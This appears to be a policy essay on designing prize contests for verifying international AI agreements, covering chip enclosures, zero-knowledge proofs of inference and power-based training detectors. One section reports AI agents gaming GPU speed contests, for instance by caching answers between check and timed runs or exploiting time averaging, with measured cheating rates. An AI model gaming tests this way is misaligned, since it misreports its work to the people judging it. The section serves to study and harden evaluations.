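Satellite images can already reveal large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) but missed all four below that size. Cooling explains much of the difference. A 10-megawatt site has an array of cooling towers on an unusually small building. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

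An organiser could give entrants images of a region, withhold a list of the known data centres there, and count entrants' hits and false alarms. This test would be cheap, but most owners of known data centres made no effort to hide them, whereas a cheating state would. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with active concealment, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. A fair test would need a disguised data centre for entrants to find, which would be enormously expensive. Publishing the winning method would also show states what to hide.

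*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that satellites probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Tracing chip sales may reveal more. By Epoch AI's count, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder can be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Tracing them requires shipping records and informants, which a government or a patient research group can gather better than contestants can.

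### Tamper-evident enclosures

Someone with a drill and enough time could compromise power meters, network taps and keys inside chips. A tamper-responsive enclosure destroys its keys or disables the chip when somebody breaks in. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show that someone broke in, so it can be simpler, but an inspector has to check it in person.

Engineers have protected small cryptographic devices this way for decades. In 2025, four devices on the market held the top rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports no public break of any of them, but says states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. AI hardware is harder to enclose because each chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid cooling it has to pass through the enclosure wall or release its heat there. According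 to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), nobody has extensively tested anti-tamper methods on AI training chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends starting with seals and cameras for chips already installed in data centres.

| Problem | Measurable goal | Cost of testing | Suitability for a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Reproduce hidden jobs exactly and flag altered ones | Low | High |
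| Chip location | Detect secret moves of more than 300 km | Low, but higher once attackers can destroy chips | Fairly high |
| Attestation | Forge a chip's signed report | Very low | High for a bounty on attacks, low for building something better |
| Inference-only devices | Stop a red team from training a model | Tens of millions of dollars for a cluster, little for the network filter | High for the filter, low for the whole device without a borrowed cluster |
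| AI inspectors | Wipe a server so that no file survives, and spot planted violations | Low | High for wiping, low for questions of judgement |
| Undeclared data centres | Find withheld sites in satellite images | Low for open sites, very high for disguised ones | Low |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Reveal break-ins by a skilled red team | A few million dollars per finalist | High if the sponsor pays for the testing |

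### The easiest problems may not be the bottleneck

Amodo's Verification SitRep tracks progress in the field. According to Lucid Computing, it shows significant progress on the algorithms behind recomputation. It grades these areas as not on track: the security of the recomputation server, verification reporting, physical security and audits, and installation assurance (making sure that network taps are correctly in place). Red-teaming of recomputation had not started.

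Lucid cites these grades to explain why its own testbed is needed, and both companies have an interest in this conclusion because they build verification hardware. The conclusion is still plausible. Cankaya, who works at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also lists the secure installation and powering of network taps as open questions. Cost would produce the same pattern, because a student can rent chips to develop a recomputation algorithm but cannot rent a data centre to drill into.

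A sponsor who chose the problems that are easiest to score would spend most of the money where the field is already moving fastest, for example on faster recomputation programs. Those programs are of little use to a verifier who can't be sure that the network tap is on the right cable.

Installation assurance would be awkward to turn into a contest. An organiser could hide a few cables that bypass the taps in a server room and ask entrants to find them, but the answer would depend heavily on that room. Lucid considers the number of devices and their installation the hardest part of going from its two servers to 100,000 chips. Paying a data-centre operator and a team of inspectors to practise would probably achieve more than a contest. Enclosures are a better use of prize money because the sponsor can define the object and many different designs might work.

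### A winning condition for an enclosure

Suppose a sponsor wants a tamper-evident enclosure for a server with eight AI chips. It might set these terms:

| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Size | Fits a standard eight-chip server in an ordinary rack |
| Cooling | Handles eight chips at 1,200 watts each for 30 days, with at most a 2% loss of speed |
| Cost | $20,000 or less per enclosure when made in batches of 1,000 |
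| Inspection | 15 minutes with portable equipment, without opening the enclosure or switching off the server |
| Attacks | 46 attempts by a red team that has the full design and ten practice units |
| Permitted misses | One, unless the red team can repeat it |
| False alarms | No more than one among 46 untouched units on first inspection, and none after a laboratory examination |

A larger enclosure is easier to design, but it holds more chips, and someone has to open it whenever one fails. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure that year is 34% for eight chips and over 97% for a rack of 72. Even with the smaller enclosure, the two sides would need a way to open and reseal it in front of each other.

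Air holes for cooling are an obvious place to insert a probe. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests forcing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that transfers its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Cankaya wants all the added verification equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally 1%. For a $400,000 server, the 10% limit is $40,000, so a $20,000 enclosure would use half the budget and leave the rest for meters and taps.

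If the prover has opened 1% of the enclosures, the sampling formula gives a 95% chance that 300 random inspections will include an opened one. At 15 minutes each, these inspections would take one inspector 75 hours, or about two weeks.

In each attack, the red team has 72 hours to clip a probe onto a marked wire inside the enclosure and close the enclosure again. The team may also replace the whole enclosure with a counterfeit. It gets practice units because a real state could rehearse on copies. Inspectors then examine the attacked and untouched units without knowing which are which.

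**Permitted misses.** An enclosure with a true miss rate of 10% would have less than a 5% chance of missing at most one of 46 successful break-ins, so passing this test is good evidence that the miss rate is below 10%. A sponsor could demand a miss rate below 5% instead, but that would take 93 successful break-ins. It would also raise the chance that those 300 inspections catch the prover only slightly, from 93% at a 10% miss rate to 94% at 5%.

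That arithmetic holds only if inspectors miss break-ins at random. A state that had found a reliable way in would use it every time, and every enclosure it opened would pass inspection. So whenever the inspectors miss a break-in, the red team should try the same method on three new units, and a second undetected break-in should disqualify the entry.

**False alarms.** A method that makes one mistake in 46 tests could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%, or about 30 false alarms in 300 inspections. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation. The laboratory examination is meant to clear wrongly flagged units before anyone makes an accusation.

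Each finalist would have to supply 102 enclosures, and a few more for repeated attacks. These would cost at least $2 million at the target price, and probably more because prototypes usually cost more than finished products. The sponsor would also have to pay the red team. Filling the enclosures with real servers would add about $41 million, but most could instead contain heaters and a dummy circuit board, with real chips only in the cooling test. A cheap first round, in which the red team spends a week attacking two units from each entrant, would remove the weak designs early.

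A month of testing cannot show how seals will age over several years of heat and vibration, and the red team may lack methods that an intelligence agency has. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* found little public information about how the top-rated devices resist tampering, probably because their makers rely partly on secrecy. A rival state is unlikely to accept an enclosure that depends on secrecy, so the sponsor would have to make the winner publish the design. The red team should therefore have the design from the start.

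## Speed prizes for cryptographic proofs of AI computation

A computer can check a zero-knowledge proof in seconds, whereas judging an enclosure contest takes a red team and millions of dollars' worth of prototypes. Such proofs would also remove a weak point of recomputation, which is that both states must trust a secure server to re-run jobs. The prover would do all the work on its own chips, and the verifier would only check the proof. The main obstacle is the computational overhead, which IFP calls "unacceptably high".

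### How a proof works

Suppose the prover claims that its model produced a certain answer. It first commits to the model's weights, as it would commit to its jobs for recomputation. It then runs the model and writes out the calculation as simple equations. For one artificial neuron with secret weights 3 and 2 and inputs 4 and 5, these would be a = 3 × 4, b = 2 × 5 and y = a + b. A large model needs billions of these equations. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the prover must first round the weights. It uses lookup tables for functions that don't reduce to adding and multiplying.

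Sending the equations to the verifier would reveal the weights, and checking them all would take as long as re-running the model. Instead, the prover combines them into polynomials that are identical only if every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier compares them at one point chosen at random from N possibilities, then

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ d / N

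With d = 2^30 (about a billion) and N = 2^158, the chance is at most 2^−128, which cryptographers treat as zero. The prover must commit to the polynomials before it learns the verifier's choice of point, so it can't adjust them to fit. It also mixes in random numbers so that no one can learn anything about the weights from the values it reveals. Real systems are more elaborate, but many rely on a check like this.

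*NanoZK* (2026) describes a way to divide the work of proving a language model's computation by layer. The prover publishes a short fingerprint of the data each layer passes to the next, and can then prove all the layers at once on separate machines. The verifier checks that the committed weights belong to the announced model and accepts the answer only if every layer's proof passes.

A proof like this ties one answer to one set of weights. Like recomputation, it can't reveal jobs that the prover never declared.

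### What proofs cost

Published proving times vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Chen and others that took about 2,646 seconds per token on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, on the same model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times for versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on ordinary processors. The lowest times for large models come from *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026).

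| Model | Tokens covered | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 16 | 526 seconds |
| Llama-2-7B, with Chen's system | 1 | 2,646 seconds |
| Llama-2-7B, with zkLLM | One complete inference | 388 seconds |
| Four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, with zkLLMPoT | 512 | 41 to 59 seconds |
| A model with 13 billion parameters, with zkLLMPoT | 512 | 131 seconds |

These tests used different hardware and covered different amounts of text, so the table can't show which system is best. A contest that ran all the systems on one machine would be useful for that reason alone.

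Karvonen and colleagues also repeat an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for the commitments. This estimate is too high because it multiplies the time for one pass through the model by 2,000. The prover can commit to the weights once and reuse the commitment. It can also wait until the answer is finished, run all the tokens through the model together and prove that single pass.

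The proof in the last row of the table takes about 1,000 times as long as ordinary inference would on a chip that sustains 100 trillion operations a second. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 13 trillion for 512 tokens and 13 billion parameters, which such a chip would finish in 0.13 seconds.

A thousandfold overhead may be tolerable if only a sample of answers needs proofs. As with recomputation, the verifier could pick 300 answers at random. At 131 seconds each, the proofs would take one machine about 11 hours. For a model 100 times larger, they would take about six weeks if proving time grew in proportion to model size, though splitting the work among several machines would shorten this.

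Long inputs are a bigger problem. A language model compares every token with every other, so ten times as much text means a hundred times as many comparisons. In *zkLLMPoT*, softmax, the step that turns these comparisons into proportions, took 56% to 64% of the proving time on the four smaller models at only 512 tokens. AI agents routinely work with far longer texts. At very short lengths, most of the proving time is fixed overhead, so length matters less. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* found that going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied proving time by only about 1.8. A contest held at one short length could therefore reward a system that is far too slow on the long texts agents use.

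### What a computer can and can't judge

Proofs suit a prize because they are much faster to check than to produce. One zkLLM proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to verify. An organiser could check hundreds of entries overnight and rank them by speed.

Checking that an honest proof passes doesn't show that a false one would fail. A system with a mistake in its equations might be very fast and accept almost anything. Entrants could also give up secrecy for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and produces each piece of the proof in far less than a millisecond, but it shows the verifier some of the model's weights and internal values. That might be acceptable to a company renting out a model whose weights are already public, but not to a state protecting its best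 model. A contest that scored only speed would rank this method far ahead of zkLLM.

### The ZPrize record

ZPrize is a series of contests that blockchain companies began in 2022. Blockchains use zero-knowledge proofs to confirm transactions cheaply or privately, so the sponsors had a commercial reason to want faster proofs. IFP, which cites ZPrize as a precedent, reports that the contests distributed over $4 million, produced average gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times and up to 150 times in one category, and made all submissions open source.

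Most of its tasks were for standard calculations inside a proof, which a computer can check directly. The best known is multi-scalar multiplication (MSM), a major bottleneck in many proof systems:

Q = s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ + … + sₙPₙ

Each P is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, each s is a large random number, and n was 2^26, or about 67 million. ZPrize's *Accelerating MSM Operations on GPU/FPGA* gave entrants starting code and access to either an Nvidia A40 graphics chip (GPU) or an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. The organisers tested entries on random inputs that entrants had not seen and averaged the times over ten trials.

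The fastest GPU entry and the fastest FPGA entry each earned 25% of the purse, and the most creative solution earned 10%. The remaining 40% was reserved for entries that beat the starting code by factors of two, three and five. For a similar task on phones, ZPrize tested every entry on the same model of Samsung phone and required each to beat the open-source library arkworks by at least 10%.

IFP's figures are mostly accurate, but they combine two editions of ZPrize. Shakyawar (2022), in *ZPrize Awards $4.4M To Foster Zero-knowledge Proofs*, reports $4,415,000 in awards and 32 submissions for the first edition. *ZPrize 2023 Announcement* (The Rollup, 2023), from ZPrize's own newsletter, puts that edition's average improvement at more than fivefold, which is consistent with IFP's range. Two teams tied in the GPU task at "well above 2x" (The Rollup, *Newsletter #7*, 2023). Gautam Botrel and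 Youssef El Housni of the blockchain company ConsenSys won the phone task with a 4.2-fold improvement. Shakyawar's list of category winners includes "ZPrize (Baseline)", which suggests that nobody beat the starting code in one category.

The 150-fold gain came in the second edition, which offered $500,000 for each of three tasks and 500,000 units of a sponsor's cryptocurrency for a fourth. Tower Research's *Snarkify Wins E2E Acceleration Prize at ZPrize* lists the gain for MSM in a web browser, measured against code from the company Demox Labs. The winning entry took 0.94 seconds, and another took 2.26 seconds and was credited with a 30-fold gain. The winner was about 2.4 times as fast as the other entry but its stated gain was five times as large, so the two gains can't both be simple ratios to the same baseline time.

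In the same edition, the GPU winner improved on its benchmark by only 17.5%, according to Binance (2024). Browser code had plenty of room for improvement, whereas GPU entrants could start from the previous year's published winning entries. The 2022 FPGA finalists struggled to beat the starting code, yet their entries were about ten times faster than standard software on an ordinary processor, so a large multiple may only reflect a slow baseline.

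Extra hardware can also inflate a reported speed-up. A team from Hong Kong Polytechnic University won a ZPrize category for Plonk, an established proof system. The university's *Ground-breaking Web3 technology in zero-knowledge cryptography* reports a speed-up of over 40% on one machine and tenfold with the work spread over several servers. Using several servers shortens the wait for a proof, but most of the tenfold gain comes from the additional machines.

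Speed alone did not always decide the winner. The security firm zkSecurity ran a category with a $500,000 prize for proving that 50 digital signatures were valid, the first ZPrize category for a complete application. Two entries used very different methods but each took about ten minutes on a laptop, and one handled long messages much better. zkSecurity's *ZPrize Came To An End! Who And How Did They Win $500,000?* explains that the judges also considered code quality and ease of auditing, had trouble deciding, and split the money evenly.

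The claim about open source is correct, since the rules required free licences and ZPrize maintains a public repository of all qualified entries from 2022. There is much less evidence of adoption. The Rollup said that "several of the ideas and submissions" were being incorporated into projects, without naming them. Botrel and El Housni planned to use their method in Linea, a ConsenSys blockchain. It beat the best existing code by 40% to 47% on two types of processor, a useful gain but much less than their 4.2-fold result in the contest. Another 2022 phone entry later ran more slowly on an iPhone than a newer version of arkworks.

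### What an elevenfold gain would leave

If a prize made the whole 131-second proof 11.3 times faster, it would take about 12 seconds, or nearly 90 times as long as the inference. A 150-fold speedup would bring it below one second, about six or seven times as long as the inference. That would be fast enough to prove a large share of a data centre's work, but the ZPrize results give no reason to think that a complete, well-optimised proof system could be made 150 times faster.

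Speeding up one operation would achieve much less. If softmax takes 60% of the proving time and becomes 11.3 times faster, the total falls to

0.4 + 0.6 / 11.3 = 0.45

of what it was, a gain of only 2.2 times. Even if softmax cost nothing, the gain would be 2.5 times. A contest for AI verification should therefore time complete proofs. ZPrize's isolated tasks are easier to judge, but their results say little about how much faster the whole system will become.

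### How entrants game a speed score

GPU-programming contests also reward the fastest correct code, and AI systems now write many of the entries. In July 2026, one entry briefly led a contest to decompose matrices on an Nvidia chip by doing none of the calculation while it was being timed. Its time was 1.2 milliseconds, and the runner-up's was 7.1.

Twinkle, the AI agent that developed the entry, describes the trick in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*. The contest software ran each entry on the test matrices to check its answers, then ran it again on the same matrices to time it. The entry saved its answers from the first run and looked them up in the second. Every answer was correct, so every check passed. The agent's best genuine solver took about 30 milliseconds. The saved-answer entry is no longer on the leaderboard.

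An AI-written entry to another contest, for Nvidia, exploited the way the organisers averaged run times. The test software called each entry 15 times and divided the total time by 15. The entry combined the 15 jobs into a single launch, so the total included the chip's fixed start-up time of about 20 microseconds only once. GPU MODE (2026), the programming community that ran the contest, found that this produced false speed-ups of 1.7 to 3.9 times in three of the four test cases. The entry's code disabled this method in the fourth case, where it would have saved almost no time. Timing and checking each call separately closes this loophole.

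Contests with cash prizes attract many entries. AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* announced one with a $1.1 million purse in March 2026. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues counted 4,889 cheating entries among 141,800 submissions to three AMD contests, or 3.45%. They then added a filter that combined fixed rules, a check for physically impossible speeds and an AI judge, and the rate fell to 0.37% of the next 40,998 submissions. Both rates exclude undetected cheating, and a single undetected entry can win first place.

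Rates of gaming can be higher when AI agents do all the optimising. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) flagged 14.5% of the submissions from Nvidia's own optimising agent as attempts to game the test. They now fix the chip's clock speed, clear its cache and run each entry in a separate process. They also score each entry by how close it comes to the fastest time the hardware allows, so a weak baseline can't inflate the result. The problem extends beyond GPU code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks for AI agents and found that frontier models could game 323 of them, or 16%, when given only the task description.

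### Requiring a machine-checked theorem

The investment firm Paradigm tried a stricter approach in July 2026 with a contest to improve Solidus, a compiler that translates programs into code that the Ethereum blockchain runs. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and the compiler whose output used the least gas won. Under the rules of Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026), an entry counted only if the proof checker Lean still accepted a theorem that the translated program behaves like the original.

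Entrants set 13 records in the first eight days, building on one another's published code. Total gas fell by a third, from 90.7 million to 60.8 million. The test programs were private, and the organisers published only the total so that entrants couldn't tune their compilers to individual programs.

A theorem covers all inputs, so it closes loopholes that a finite set of tests would miss. But Solidus's theorem guarantees only that whatever the compiler produces is correct, so a compiler that refused to translate anything would satisfy it. Paradigm uses the private tests to check that the compiler still handles the programs it should. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* also warns that entrants could probably exploit subtle gaps in the formal verification.

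Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* describes a companion contest to find gaps in Paradigm's formal mathematical model of Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language. Entrants submit a program that behaves differently in the model than on the real system. The organisers run each program on both and compare the results, so they don't have to trust the entrant's account. Each new fault earns a point but no money. An AI agent repairs the model after each find, so resubmitting the same fault in a different program earns nothing.

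The two contests concern different models. The compiler theorem covers the step from an intermediate language to the code Ethereum runs, while Spec Hunt tests the model of Solidity, which Paradigm needs for a part of the compiler it has not yet built. Someone could therefore find every fault in the Solidity model without testing the assumptions behind the theorem. A sponsor who copies the idea should make sure both contests concern the same model.

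For zero-knowledge proofs, the most useful theorem would be that no one can feasibly produce an accepted proof of a false answer. Entrants would have to prove this about their actual code, under stated cryptographic assumptions. This requirement would once have excluded almost everyone, but Paradigm built its compiler and proof in ten weeks with about $150,000 worth of AI use. People guided the work, but no human wrote or read any of the code. A sponsor could therefore reasonably ask for such a theorem in the final round.

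### Terms for a proof contest

An organiser could ask entrants to prove the output of one open model with 13 billion parameters, on one named chip, at 512 tokens and again at 8,192. Entrants could prepare the commitment to the weights beforehand, because a real prover would do that only once. Every timed run would use a new input, so entrants could not reuse saved answers. Each run should start in a fresh process, and the clock should stop only when the complete proof reaches a separate machine that checks it.

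The sponsor should measure gains against the best published system, after tuning it for the contest's chip. It should also limit the size of a proof and the time to check it, or entrants will shift work from the prover to the verifier.

The rules need to state a minimum security level, because entrants can easily gain speed by weakening security. In the earlier example, an entrant could use smaller numbers, cutting N from 2^158 to 2^64 and raising the chance of accepting a false claim to 2^−34, or one in 17 billion. That is too high for most practical systems, which generate the random point with a hash function so that the two sides don't have to exchange messages. A cheat can then try billions of variations in private until one passes. The sponsor should require 128-bit security, meaning that a cheat would need around 2^128 attempts, and have cryptographers check each finalist's security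 calculation.

A second prize should go to anyone who breaks a leading entry. A false proof would be easy to judge, because the attacker would submit one that the entry's verifier accepts and the organiser would run the model to confirm that its output differs from the one claimed. In November 2024, zkSecurity found a fault of this kind in the live network of Aleo, the company that launched ZPrize. It could have let someone create coins without proper checks. The speed winner might receive a quarter of the money at once and the rest after three months without a successful attack.

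Leaks are harder to test, but a guessing game would catch some. In each round, the organiser would secretly pick one of two models that give the same answers to the contest's questions, produce a proof with it, and ask the attacker which model it was. An attacker who is right in at least 70 of 100 rounds should be paid, because someone guessing at random would do that well in only about one in 25,000 such games.

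## Contests between builders and attackers

Most of the security of a zero-knowledge proof comes from mathematics, so an organiser can wait and offer a second prize for attacks on the leading entries. A contest for workload classification needs attackers from the first round, because a program that detects AI training from measurements on a power cable has no comparable mathematical guarantee.

### What power and network readings reveal

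According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the chips' power use peaks together about once a second during training, as they calculate, pause to exchange results and start again. Inference has no such regular pattern because the mix of requests changes from step to step. A probe clamped to one chip's power cable shows finer detail, including a short dip while the chip updates the model's weights, which doesn't happen during inference.

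Network traffic gives similar clues. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the number of chips involved, steady use near full capacity and particular patterns of communication as signs of large-scale training. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a tool that helps cloud companies diagnose customers' slow training jobs. It can pick out separate jobs from about a minute of traffic records, because the chips in one job exchange data only with each other. However, those customers weren't hiding anything, and the tool can't detect traffic that stays inside a single machine. Baker and colleagues note the same problem for verification, since taps between servers or racks would show less than taps closer to the chips.

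Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format and the data, and the prover chooses both. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. Even a schedule that matched the expected energy could hide at least 41%. Letting the verifier re-run the declared work, along with other restrictions, reduced the worst case to 5.9%. A contest based on power alone should therefore test whether training took place, and contests that test the amount of computation should use recomputation.

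### Why accuracy on honest workloads says little

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The operator controls the software that these readings pass through, so a real verifier would also need hardware that prevents forgery.

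Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by putting an external probe on the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and taking ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on.

Both teams then tried to disguise training, and their classifiers did much worse. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. A classifier trained only on ordinary work caught between 6% and 96% of the first round's disguised runs, depending on the disguise, and between 0% and 91% of the second round's. After training on a disguise, the classifier caught every run that used it. In the last round, the attackers had a copy of the previous classifier,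 and their best disguise escaped it 94% of the time. After retraining on other disguises of this kind, the classifier caught only 43% to 87% of runs that used a disguise it had not seen.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time after training on the others. The fourth mixes small updates to part of the model with a lot of ordinary inference, and detection ranged from 48% to 88%. The researchers then added a rule to detect the trace these updates leave, which raised detection to at least 98%. No attacker had a turn after that, so in this study, as in the other, the side that moved last looked stronger.

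Putting a probe on every chip would also mean installing and guarding a lot of equipment. Kimpson and colleagues instead simulated a single meter for a whole data centre and found that two readings a second were enough to detect training. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their detector recognised at least 96% of five-minute windows of undisguised training. Of the eight disguises tested, only greatly varying the amount of work in each training step worked well. The best form of this disguise hid 73% of windows. Watching for a whole day caught 87% of the runs that used it, but nearly all the rest would have escaped this test however long the verifier watched.

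*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that doesn't require the verifier to anticipate disguises. The verifier records a chip's current while it does the work its operator has declared, and later raises an alarm if the current looks different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. But the recordings are made on the operator's own chips, which is a serious weakness. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of disguised training completely and give no sign that anything was wrong.

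| Study | What it measured | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | A chip's own readings, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre | At least 96% of windows detected | 27% of windows detected, and 87% of runs within a day |
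| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with declared work | All 188 hidden episodes detected | No test against attackers who adapted to the detector |

Detectors can also fail when honest work changes. Kimpson took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and ran them on new recordings from the same type of chip. One labelled as training all of the declared "prefill" work, in which a model reads a prompt. The other flagged only 2.4% of that work, but missed one disguise every time.

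In all these studies, the people who built the detectors also designed the attacks. They may have tried hard, but someone who wants to publish a detector has little reason to spend six months trying to defeat it. A prize would give outsiders a reason to do that work.

### Rules for a detector contest

An organiser could start cheaply with a few chips and power probes. Amodo hosts the equipment that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson used, and they published their recordings, so builders could start practising immediately.

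Builders would submit programs that read telemetry and decide whether training took place. Attackers would submit training programs, which the organiser would run on its own chips. If attackers sent recordings instead, they could forge them. The organiser would also test the model that comes out, because a program that looks exactly like inference is no use to a cheat if it doesn't improve the model. The contest could have three rounds:

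1. Builders submit detectors, and attackers who have not seen them submit disguises. The organiser publishes all the code and results.
2. Both sides revise their entries and play again. Attackers may now also interfere with the recordings that builders use to set their alarm thresholds.
3. Builders hand over their final detectors, including the code. Attackers get six weeks to study them, and only the attacks they then submit count towards the prizes.

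The last round favours attackers on purpose, because a state could study a detector for years before cheating and might well obtain a copy even if the detector was supposed to be secret. A builder who thinks of a repair afterwards can publish it, but should not get credit for it until somebody has attacked the repaired version.

**The score.** A detector that always raises an alarm never misses anything, so the organiser should first set a limit on false alarms, such as one in 1,000 honest runs. It can then rank the detectors that meet the limit by how much they leave for a cheat to gain. Suppose a disguised run escapes detection with probability m and needs a fraction c more computing than honest training to produce an equally good model. Then

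hidden yield = m / (1 + c)

An attacker's yield is the undetected progress they can expect from a given amount of computing, as a share of what honest training would achieve. One disguise survived a day of simulated metering 13% of the time and needed 93% more computing than honest training in a small-scale test, so its yield was 0.13 / 1.93, or about 7%.

A builder's score should depend on the highest yield that any attacker achieves. Averages can mislead, as in this invented example:

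| Disguise | Extra computing | Missed by detector A | Yield against A | Missed by detector B | Yield against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower training | 50% | 1% | 0.7% | 12% | 8% |
| Training mixed with inference | 100% | 1% | 0.5% | 10% | 5% |
| Smaller updates | 25% | 25% | 20% | 9% | 7.2% |

Detector B should win, even though it misses about 10% of runs on average and detector A misses 9%. A cheat facing detector A would always use smaller updates and get a yield of 20%, while the best yield available against detector B is 8%.

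Organizers could pay attackers for the highest yield against each leading detector. Attackers would then have a reason to look for disguises that sacrifice little yield, as well as ones that evade detection.

**How disguises hinder training.** The organiser has to use the quality of the finished model to measure how much a disguise hinders training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much text the disguised program processed per second. Their four disguises reduced this speed by 28% to 69%, so training on the same amount of text would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The best disguise against the simulated meter never leaves the chips idle, so it should not reduce this speed at all. Yet it needed 93% more text to train an equally good model, or 81% more after careful tuning.

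Including the attacker's overhead in the score could also make a weak detector look better than it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state could easily tolerate training 20% more slowly if that made training look like inference. A state with plenty of spare chips might accept a threefold overhead. The organiser should therefore publish the miss rates too, so that a government that expects its rival to accept the overhead can judge the detector by those rates alone.

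Honest workloads need as much variety as the disguises. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a non-AI program with a regular cycle can set off their detector. The final round should include such programs and some kinds of inference that builders have not seen, or it will understate how often false alarms would occur in use.

### How much 300 tests can prove

Suppose the winning detector catches all 300 disguised runs in the final. Under the sampling formula for recomputation, a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would have only a 4.9% chance of doing this. The organiser can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For any test without a miss, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate 95% upper limit. A single miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

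The trials must be independent for this to work. If an organiser cut one day of training into 288 five-minute windows, a disguise that worked in one window would probably work in the next, since the same program would be running on the same chips. The organiser would learn little more than from a single trial. Kimpson's 188 episodes would put the miss rate below 1.6% if they were independent, but they all came from one chip on one day and used the same basic disguise.

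The limit also applies only to the attacks that people tried, in the proportions they tried them. If the 300 runs consist of ten runs each of 30 disguises, catching a disguise all ten times shows only that its miss rate is below 26%. This matters because a cheat will not pick among the 30 at random. The organiser could use ten runs of each to find the most promising disguises and then test the best of those 300 times, but this would still not cover disguises that nobody thought of.

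False alarms matter because most checks will be of honest work. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real violation and the detector catches every violation. In 100,000 checks, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 100 true alarms and 999 false ones, or about ten false alarms for each true one. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, which would give about 31 false alarms for each true one. Its users could raise the threshold for an alarm, but they would then miss more violations.

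A verifier can do better by combining evidence over time. In the simulated data centre, a test that combined a day of readings raised three false alarms in 2,000 honest runs. If one run in 1,000 were a violation, the test would raise fewer than two false alarms for each true one.

To show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the organiser would need about 3,000 honest runs without an alarm. Kimpson's monitor raised no alarms on declared inference, but the test covered only 0.475 hours, so the true rate could be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour (3 ÷ 0.475).

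How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish that anyone broke the rules. Ten false alarms for each true one may be tolerable if the next step is to recompute a few jobs from the hour in question, but would not be if the next step is a public accusation.

### IFP's adversarial grand challenge

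A detector contest on a few chips leaves out much of what a state could do, such as bypassing a meter or moving work to another machine. IFP's adversarial grand challenge would let teams try this on real clusters. IFP suggests the following steps:

1. The consortium, AIVEC, asks AI companies and governments what kinds of agreement they might want in future.
2. It invites teams to apply. They could be national AI institutes, AI companies or others.
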